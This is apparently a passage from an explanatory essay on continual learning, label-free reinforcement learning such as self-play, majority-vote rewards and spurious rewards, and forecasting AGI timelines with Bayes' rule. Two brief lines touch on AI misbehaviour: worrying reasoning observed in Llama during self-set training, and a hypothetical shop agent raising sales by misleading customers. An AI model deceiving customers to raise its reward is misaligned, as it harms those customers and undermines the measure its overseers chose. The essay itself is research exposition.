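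The model had enough capacity for both facts, since weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. But gradient descent reduces the error on the current examples, and nothing in the new example indicates that the old answer matters. Developers avoid this problem in pretraining by mixing all the material together, so that the model keeps training on each kind, but experience at work arrives in order and may never repeat.

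### Proposed cures

The simplest fix is replay, which means mixing old examples with new ones. It works, but it requires storing the old data and training on it again, and a model trained on trillions of tokens can revisit only a small sample each time.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), another benchmark for language-model agents, cites two older alternatives. In "Learning without Forgetting", the developer records the old network's outputs for the new examples, then trains the network to keep those outputs while it learns the new task. Siméoni and colleagues used a related idea when they trained DINOv3 to preserve patterns from an earlier checkpoint. Gradient episodic memory stores a few old examples and blocks any change that would increase the error on them. In the two-weight network, it would raise the first weight and lower the second by the same amount, reaching 3 and −1, which gets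 both facts right. In a large model, a few examples would cover only a small part of the knowledge that needs protecting.

In an ordinary language model, the response to the current input changes with every word, but the weights don't change after training. Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds groups of weights that change at speeds in between. Each group updates at a fixed interval, so groups with short intervals adapt to the current conversation while those with long intervals keep older knowledge. The test model, Hope, did better than standard transformers of similar size at predicting text and at finding facts in long inputs. These results support the design but don't show that it solves the problem of learning from new experience, because the models were small and the tests didn't measure learning a job over several months.

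Continual backpropagation, which Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed advocate, addresses a different failure, in which a network trained for a very long time on changing tasks can lose its ability to learn anything new, even if it doesn't need to remember the old tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

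The proposed remedy is to keep replacing a few of the network's units. The software keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the output. It periodically resets some of the least useful units to random starting values and sets their outgoing connections to zero so that they don't disturb what the network already does. The network always had some fresh units to learn with, and it kept its ability to learn over thousands of tasks. This is a remedy for lost plasticity, and a complete system would also need one for lost stability.

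The name of Sutton's company, Oak Lab, resembles OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), an agent design he presented in 2025. An OaK agent would notice features of its surroundings, set itself the goal of producing them, learn how to do so, and use the results to plan. Every part of the agent would keep learning during use. Sutton presented OaK as a vision that still depends on better methods for continual learning in large networks. If it worked, it would reduce the need for human-made tasks and narrow the gap in continual learning between current AI and a general unsupervised learner.

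### Longer inputs or changing weights?

The best evidence that longer inputs could be enough comes from ARC-AGI-3. With the same weights and reasoning setting, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% only because it kept more of its own thinking in its input. On Continual Learning Bench, the simplest way of using the input also gave the best result. Storing experience as text also lets a company read, correct and delete it, and keep it separate for each customer, all of which is hard to do with weights.

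However, these tests fit or nearly fit in a model's input, while the information a worker takes in over the course of a job doesn't. Suppose a worker reads and hears 20,000 words a day. That is about 27,000 tokens, so an input with room for a million tokens would be full after 37 working days. From then on, the system has to drop something or summarise it, as Claude Code did when it lost the reasons behind Patel's improvements. An outside memory avoids the limit on length, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that it only moves the old problem into the memory. A system that saves everything collects duplicates and contradictions and may retrieve the wrong entry, while one that saves selectively may throw away something it will need.

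Byrnes's objection to longer inputs is about which ideas a model can represent, not how much it can store. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this objection, because its designers used only basic concepts such as objects, symmetry and bouncing. Astra had to work out how each game combined them, but it didn't have to form any concept that was missing from its training. A fair test of Byrnes's claim would need a field with new concepts that each build on the last.

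Some evidence suggests that changing a model's weights can help it learn from very little. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, the most successful new technique was test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights on a puzzle's few examples before the model answers. It reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The following year, a team from NVIDIA won with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using a model of only 4 billion parameters with test-time training and computer-generated puzzles. Reasoning models with fixed weights have since done much better on both tests, though they are also far larger. Test-time training may only help small models catch up, or it may benefit large models too.

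The two methods can also work together. Developers who retrained a system every day, as in *AI 2027*, could keep the day's events in its input and train whatever proved useful into its weights overnight. They would still need to prevent forgetting, but they could test each new version before releasing it, which they can't do with a model that changes after every conversation.

Continual Learning Bench could help settle the question. Its rules allow any method of learning, but Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that keep their experience as text. They hope others will enter systems that change their weights. The most informative experiment would give both kinds of system the same base model and thousands of linked problems, far more than fit in the model's input. If the text-based system stopped improving while the other continued, forecasters would have good reason to think the current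 way of deploying models can't produce a learner that gets better at a job for years. If both kept improving at a similar rate, a fixed model with good notes might be enough for most work.

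## Testing whether a system can improve without human-made answers

Continual Learning Bench scores an agent after every problem, so somebody had to decide in advance what counts as a good answer. A general unsupervised learner would often have to learn without such scores. Researchers have tried several ways to produce useful rewards without human-made answers, and the oldest success comes from board games.

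### Why self-play worked in board games

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined self-play with other techniques, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) reports that experts had expected this level of play to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, but AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, started with the rules and random moves and became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go.

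Board games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the games perfectly. Every game has a clear result, so nobody has to judge the moves. A program can start a new game immediately and play much faster than people. Because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, the games stay at a useful level of difficulty.

In January 2024, Irpan described self-play as a way to turn computing power into data. For MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, DeepMind used 16 of Google's AI chips per board game for training and 1,000 to play the games that the program trained on. Irpan recalled that self-play had worked only in game-like settings that had at most a few hundred different objects and a true reward that was neither too easy nor too hard to get, and that could be reset quickly.

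Most work doesn't meet these conditions. A negotiator can't replay a meeting a million times, and no program can tell whether a psychotherapy session went well. Irpan still expected similar ideas to work for language models at some point. People would then give feedback only to set up an initial reward for a new use, or to check samples of the models' output. This would lower *b*, the work per skill in the formula for human work.

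### A model that sets its own problems

Programming shares some advantages of board games, because a computer can run a program and check the result. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on puzzles that the model invents itself. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the input 5 gives the output 11. The model practises finding whichever part is missing: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program.

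Training repeats four steps:

1. The model sees a few earlier puzzles and proposes a different one.
2. Python runs the proposed program. The software discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package, or gives different results on two runs.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model for both roles, setting puzzles and solving them.

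A correct solution earns 1. If the model solves a share *s* of its attempts at a puzzle, the reward for having proposed it is

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Under this formula, a puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for the hardest puzzles that the model can sometimes solve.

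The only example supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores on public coding and mathematics tests before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
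| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 overall after training. The best comparison model, which trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6, although it started from a different version of Qwen2.5. On Llama, human-made problems worked better, raising the score by 4.5 points instead of 3.2.

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, even though the model had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as general reasoning carrying over from programming to mathematics. The training may instead have made the model better at using mathematics it already knew.

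People still created Python, chose the kinds of puzzle, and wrote the code that the model learned from in pretraining. But because one judge could check an unlimited number of puzzles, this approach needs far less work than building a separate environment for each skill by hand. Nobody reviews what the model practises, though. Llama occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning during this training, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

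R-Zero, another system from 2025, also uses one model to set problems and another to solve them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the setter gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident. The solver gets a reward for giving its most frequent answer, and no program checks whether that answer is correct. R-Zero therefore doesn't need a checker for each subject, but it can reward mistakes.

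### A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of majority vote on its own. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" five times and gets 408, 408, 398, 408 and 418. The most common answer is 408, so the software gives each 408 a reward of 1 and the other two answers 0, then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Since 408 is correct, a teacher would have given the same five rewards.

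Now suppose the answers are 398, 398, 388, 418 and 401, and all five are wrong. Both 398s are wrongly rewarded because 398 is the most common answer. The other three rightly get no reward, so three of the five rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, one model's most common answer was right for only 37% of problems at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers varied so much.

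The 92% overstates how informative the reward was. That model solved about 13% of the problems per attempt, so a reward that was always 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

In the full method, the model gives 64 answers to each question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. It trains on the test questions themselves, without the official answers, and then takes the test.

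| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions. Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the model did more than memorise its most common answers. In one case, single answers from the trained model scored over 20 points higher than the starting model's majority vote among 16 answers. This is possible because the votes improve as the model improves.

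### Labels that support one another

A vote requires short answers that software can compare. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for judgements such as whether a claim is true or which of two replies is more helpful. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, and gives each set the score

U = α × P − I

To calculate P, the software hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I. If the model gives three hidden labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, P is −0.43. If it gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, P is −2.12, so the first set scores better on P.

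Labeling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict, so people supply a simple rule, for example that two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the software picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions by choosing the fix that scores best. It keeps the change if the total score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. Finally, developers fine-tune the model on the labels.

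With Llama 3 models, this method worked as well as training on correct labels for spotting wrong mathematics solutions and common misconceptions. It worked better than training on paid annotators' labels for judging which reply was more helpful and harmless. It also guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The judge was another Anthropic reward model, so an outside test would be more convincing.

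The researchers also built a task on which the method should fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked a Llama model to label the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem didn't include mentioning the sun. A model that edited Patel's podcast would have the same problem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the whole process semi-supervised. The labelling step uses no human answers, but the pretrained model, which acts as a prior, learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness from text that people wrote.

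### When wrong rewards also help

A reward can raise a model's score even if it contains no information about the right answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by about 24 points.

Part of the explanation may be the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limits restrict only decreases. Random increases and decreases then make common behaviour slightly more common. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this strengthened behaviours from pretraining, such as Qwen's tendency to write code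 as it reasons.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them and Llama completed 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers of the network that seem to switch it to memorised answers. However, it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it is trying to explain.

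Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and calculates that the bias from GRPO's limits is too small to explain them. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama also improved with false rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, although it almost never wrote code. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) describes the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and settings. It also reports that the gains from random rewards mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model.

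Some of the improvement doesn't require training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Starting scores also depend heavily on how researchers test a model. Zuo and colleagues measured 46.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 before training, while Zhao and colleagues measured 64.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat the original model when that model is given a few examples in its prompt.

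A forecaster should therefore look for a control with random rewards and calculate

gain from the information in the reward = gain with the method − gain with random rewards

In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, training with correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Correct answers therefore added 7.7 points beyond random rewards, about a quarter of the total gain.

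### How long the gains last

He and colleagues analysed what happens when training with a majority vote continues. If the leading answer has probability p, a full update would change it to

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far the training lets the model move. Suppose p is 0.4 and k is 2. The probability rises to 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84, and after ten updates it is 99.9%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so a popular mistake becomes just as certain as a popular truth. He and colleagues call this sharpening, and show that other rewards based on a model's own confidence have the same effect.

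They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers, or slightly better. Later, the model's answers to the same problem became more consistent but less accurate. Tuning only delayed the decline, and even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards failed differently. One that multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer led to very short answers, while rewards for low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

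When the team trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it just became more confident.

Collapse also depends on the number of problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on two other tests, even though almost all the majority answers were wrong. The model can't have learned the mathematics from those answers, so this result resembles the gains from random rewards.

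*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) independently found that every label-free method it tested eventually collapsed, and that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed immediately with all of them. Its results come from stopping each run when accuracy on a separate set of problems was highest. Choosing the stopping point this way requires correct answers for that set, even though the training itself uses no labels.

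*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) examines why training on more problems can make a model worse. Training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, and these effects can add up to one shared change that overwhelms everything else. Removing that change prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. A second effect between problems can protect the model, so more data isn't always harmful. Developers can't yet use the theory to predict collapse, because its predictions were no more accurate than assuming every run would collapse.

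*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the size of the majority among a model's answers to each problem and how often the leading answer changes, and intervenes when the correct answer seems about to lose its lead. This can help only when the correct answer already has a majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool before the vote, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning.

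He and colleagues also think outside checks are more promising, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. In one test, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. A model that checked its own arithmetic kept improving, and the score of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to over 80%. The result is preliminary, and few tasks have answers that are so easy to check.

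### New ability, or better use of old ability?

The results so far don't yet show whether training without human-made answers gives a model new abilities or brings out abilities it already had from pretraining on human text.

The second reading is much better supported for votes and other measures of self-agreement. Sharpening can only favour answers that the model already gives. The TTRL results also suggest that the starting models could do more than their scores showed. Before training, a small Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, which a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain. Training raised its score on the easiest problems by 45 points and shortened its answers to them by 73%, but added only 17 points on the hardest. Much of what it learned may have been to answer briefly and in the right format.

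The best argument that this kind of training can create new ability is AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game. Absolute Zero's answers are likewise checked by something outside the model, and its larger models were still improving after 200 training steps on puzzles like those they practised. A model that keeps setting itself harder problems and gets reliable feedback could in principle go far beyond where it started. Absolute Zero's published gains don't show that this has happened, because other training already gives similar scores on the same tests.

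The two readings also differ less in practice than they seem to. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 256 attempts include a correct answer 92% of the time. Training that raises the chance to 60% adds nothing the model couldn't already produce, but it turns a useless tool into a useful one. Bringing out existing abilities can therefore speed up the automation of familiar tasks. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires learning things that nobody has written down should count it as much less progress.

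### An experiment to separate the readings

Researchers could test this by controlling what a model has read. They would train two small models from scratch on the same public text, but remove everything about one branch of mathematics from the second model's copy. They would then write new problems in that branch and a program to check the answers.

Before any further training, each model would attempt every problem 10,000 times. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.03%. The experiment would use only problems that neither model solved, and would exclude multiple-choice problems because a model could guess the answers.

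Both models would then train in several ways, with equal computing power: by majority vote, by setting their own problems with the program as judge, with random rewards, and with correct answers. Another copy would get no training, only a few worked examples in its prompt. None of the final test problems would appear in the training.

If self-training helps only the model that has read about the subject, it is drawing out knowledge the model already had. If the model that hasn't read about the subject also starts to solve the problems, and random rewards don't have this effect, that model has gained a new ability. The results so far suggest that training by majority vote would not produce a new ability. It is much harder to predict what would happen if a model set its own problems and a program judged the answers, and forecasters would learn more from that test.

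### Learning skills without any reward

Some systems learn without human text, so their abilities can't come from pretraining on it. In unsupervised skill discovery, a simulated body learns to move in many ways before anyone gives it a task. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method, GenDa.

The system learns a kind of map, φ, on which each situation is a point. Situations one step apart can be at most one unit apart on the map, so distant points take many steps to reach. At the start of each attempt, the software picks a random direction z on the map, which stands for a skill. The reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

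r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If z is (1, 0) and the body moves from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.3) on the map, the reward is 0.6, the distance the body moved in the chosen direction. Calculating this reward doesn't require a person to define walking or turning.

Earlier methods wasted much of their data because the map keeps changing. A recording made for one skill may later look like another, but the software kept training on it under its old label. GenDa gives each recording a new label, the direction in which the body actually went on the current map. Abbeel's method for learning from failed attempts relabels data in the same way. The system could then satisfy its training objective by giving every recording the same label, so the objective includes an extra term that spreads the directions out.

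A skill should also work in more than one place. With an earlier method, a body that had always started from the same spot moved differently when it used the same skill from another spot. GenDa hides the information already in the map, which is mostly about location, from the part that controls the body.

Park and colleagues compared GenDa with four earlier methods on simulated bodies and robot hands. GenDa reached the widest range of situations in every environment and was the only method to learn meaningful skills for a simulated dog and fish. It learned these new abilities without human answers, but a wide range of movement doesn't by itself accomplish useful work. To get a humanoid through a maze, for example, a second controller still has to learn which skills to use, and a person defines its reward. The simulator also provides the quick resets and exact rules that made self-play possible.

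### The era of experience

In 2025 David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton proposed that AI should enter an "era of experience". According to Zuo and colleagues, Silver and Sutton argue that current systems depend too heavily on human supervision and should improve through their own experience. Zuo and colleagues present TTRL as a first step in this direction.

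TTRL is a small step, because it trains on a fixed set of questions, while an agent that learned from experience for months would keep facing new ones. The evidence on collapse suggests that such an agent couldn't rely on agreement among its own answers for that long, since this works best on small sets of problems and for a limited number of steps. The agent would also need to stay able to learn, which is the problem Sutton's work on continual learning addresses.

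Rewards from the outside world would avoid the first problem. An agent that ran a shop could learn from its sales, and one that designed drugs could learn from laboratory results. These rewards need no human answer for each attempt, but they arrive more slowly than the result of a chess game and are harder to interpret. People would still have to choose what to measure, and check that the agent wasn't raising sales by misleading customers.

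## Turning the measurements into a probability and a date

An agent that learned its job from sales figures or laboratory results would be much closer to a general unsupervised learner than current systems are. If somebody built one, a forecaster could decide how far to move a date by estimating how much more likely that result is if the gap is small than if the gap is large. The same method works for each new result. Adding up the four distances won't work because they have different units.

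It's best to make these estimates before the results come in, because people easily persuade themselves afterward that they expected a surprising result, or that it proves what they already believed. "A small gap" also needs a checkable definition. Suppose it means that some system will pass the following test by the end of 2029, and a large gap means that none will.

### A test that would settle the question

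1. The developers publish a recipe, including the starting weights, the way the system learns and the harness, and can't change it afterwards.
2. Outsiders choose several unfamiliar subjects with different kinds of data, such as an invented language, the signals from a new instrument, and the office routines of a small company.
3. The system gets about as much material, practice and help from a teacher as a person who is new to the subject.
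4. Nobody writes labels, rewards, practice tasks or a simulator for it.
5. The system does about as well as the person. It still does a month later, after learning the other subjects, and it hasn't lost its older skills.
6. A group outside the laboratory that built the system repeats the test and reports every run.

The office routines may be the hardest of these subjects. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models have improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. He thinks one cause is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel on identical copies. A thousand agents can each repair their own copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can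 build imitations of popular websites, but for now this takes a lot of work.

Nobody can accurately simulate a court case, an election campaign or a new business, so a system that masters such work has to learn from a small amount of messy experience. Patel mentions other reasons for the slow progress on websites, such as a shortage of good image data in pretraining, so the website example alone doesn't prove his point. The test therefore includes at least one subject that developers can't simulate for training.

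### Results that should count for less

Some impressive results meet few of these conditions. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean checks every step and a model can try as often as needed, so mathematics is where a slow learner with a lot of computing power should do best. But that explanation is easy to give after the result, and a forecaster who would have given such a proof a 1% chance if the gap was large has to treat it as strong evidence that the gap is small.

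Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models has changed, and has suggested using them to track AI progress. Perplexity can fall because a developer used more text or more computers, so these figures would be informative about the gap only if OpenAI also published how much text each model was trained on.

In other recent experiments, models change their weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded mathematics problems, and a Python workspace without training tools. In the best of eight reported sessions, the model's edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight, it withdrew its edit. Every session started from the original weights,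 so the gains didn't build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication.

Two weeks earlier, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes this as repairing a known bug, so the small model may have had much of the ability already. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the work, told the newspaper that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Neither experiment involved an unfamiliar subject.

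Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, comes closer. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including one in which Brazil wins the 2034 football World Cup, so that no model could already know the answers. A language model turned these scenarios into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. After further training on this material, a second model, Gemma 3, answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for a competing method. An ordinary database search was still better for exact figures such as wind speeds. The scenarios contain new facts but no new concepts, and the researchers have not yet run Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

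### Results that should count against a small gap

Patel says AI companies are betting that training on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general problem-solver. On this view, a model can learn slowly in training as long as it learns quickly within a session. Patel agrees that models have been getting better at learning within a session.

Forecasters would have good evidence that the bet had failed, and that the gap was large, if developers spent ten times as much on environments and their models still did poorly at jobs for which nobody had built one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model can get worse if its developer trains it on short inputs and then lets customers use long ones. Patel thinks this is an early hint of such a failure, because it suggests to him that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long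 ones, though he admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

The companies' spending is a kind of evidence about how close a human-like learner is. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it odd that some people both expect AGI soon and welcome the growth of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. A supply chain of firms now builds environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close.

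Heavy spending on training environments is only weak evidence that the gap to a general unsupervised learner is large, because a company doesn't know how close such a learner is, and it can sell better spreadsheet skills right away. Suppose the probability that companies spend heavily on environments is 80% if the gap is small and 95% if it is large. Seeing them do so would lower the probability of a small gap only from 30% to about 27%. Failed attempts by outsiders to repeat a celebrated result should usually be stronger evidence.

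### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns such estimates into a new probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the gap is small) / (chance of the result if the gap is large)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and forecasters should replace them with their own.

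| Possible result by the end of 2027 | Chance if small | Chance if large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model learns an invented subject from a person's amount of material, and outsiders confirm it | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| A model in public use changes its weights every day for six months and keeps its old skills | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| A model edits its own weights and gains ten points on a mathematics test | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
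| Another famous theorem gets a computer-checked proof | 98% | 95% | 1.03 |
| Models still fail at most jobs that have no environment | 40% | 85% | 0.47 |

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the gap is small. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. If a model then learns the invented subject, the odds become 0.43 × 3 = 1.29, which is a probability of 56%.

A month later, the same laboratory reports that the same model has done well on a collection of invented subjects. A model that has learned one invented subject will probably do well on others like it, so the ratio for the later result should assume that the earlier one has already happened. If the chance of the later result is now 90% with a small gap and 80% with a large one, the ratio is 1.125, and the probability rises only from 56% to 59%. Multiplying by 3 again would count much of the same evidence twice, giving odds of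 3.86 and a probability of 79%.

Two results overlap in this way when they come from the same model, training method or harness, or when the same flaw could explain both. Leaked test questions are a common flaw. Irpan wrote in 2024 that every surprising language-model result seemed to draw accusations of leakage, and that these were getting harder to check. If a leak could plausibly explain a result, that result would be fairly likely even with a large gap, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

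The absence of a result is also evidence. If no model has learned the invented subject by the end of 2027, the ratio is 40% / 80%, or 0.5, and the chance of a small gap falls from 30% to 18%. It shouldn't fall much further, because progress can come without much warning. Irpan recalls that the Go programmer Rémi Coulom predicted that superhuman Go was about ten years away one year before the first signs that it was possible.

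### From the gap to a date

The forecaster also needs the chance of human-level AI in each case. Suppose it is 60% by the end of 2030 if the gap is small and 10% if it is large. If p is the probability of a small gap, then

P(human-level AI by 2030) = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

To get a median date, the forecaster has to assume something about the years after 2030. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance in each case. Starting from the end of 2026, the figures above imply about 20% a year if the gap is small and 2.6% if it is large.

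| Evidence | Small gap | Human-level AI by 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 30% | 25% | 2040 |
| One result with a ratio of 3 | 56% | 38% | 2033 |
| Two overlapping results, counted correctly | 59% | 40% | late 2032 |
| The same two results, counted as independent | 79% | 50% | early 2031 |
| No result by the end of 2027, on the same starting assumptions | 18% | 19% | 2046 |

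The median date moves much more than the probability. One result adds 13 percentage points to the probability of a general unsupervised learner by 2030 but makes the median date seven years earlier. This is because the original median depended mostly on the slow case, in which each extra year adds little probability. Giving the probability by each of several years is therefore more useful than giving the median alone.

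A forecaster who gives human-like learning a low weight would put the two chances closer together. If they were 40% for a small gap and 35% for a large one, the same result would raise the forecast by only about one point. The likelihood ratio is also a guess. A forecaster who could justify any ratio between 2 and 5 should report the updated chance of a small gap as 46% to 68%.

### Irpan's attempt to say no

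Irpan did part of this exercise in 2020, in a passage headed "Trying Hard To Say No". He assumed that AGI would come soon, worked out how that might happen, and then asked whether he could dismiss the story. He explained in 2024 that he did this because someone who thinks AGI is far away should at least be able to refute their own best argument that it is near.

His story needed few new ideas. Somebody would turn a large language model into a tool that made people far more productive, customers would pay for it, and the income would buy computers for larger models. He concluded that this was unlikely because too many things had to go right. In January 2024 he revisited the story and wrote, "And then everything I thought was unlikely came true," though the details he gave were more mixed.

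| What the 2020 story needed | What Irpan reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A tool that greatly increases productivity | ChatGPT was "not a huge productivity booster", but people paid for it |
| Income above costs | Midjourney claimed to be profitable, while Microsoft supposedly lost $20 per user on Copilot |
| Money for more computers | Technology companies and investors were spending billions |
| Similar methods for text, images and sound | Models handled text and images, and video generators were improving |
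| Research that concentrates on methods that scale | Transformers had become the default |
| Object tracking and basic physics learned from images alone | He did not return to this |

Most of these conditions could have been met even if the gap was still large. ChatGPT didn't have to learn on the job to attract customers, and investors will pay for a useful product no matter how slowly it learned. The conditions were good evidence that scaling would continue, and Irpan used them that way when he moved only his early dates. The condition about tracking and physics was the most closely related to the gap, and BabyZWM did not come close to meeting it until 2026.

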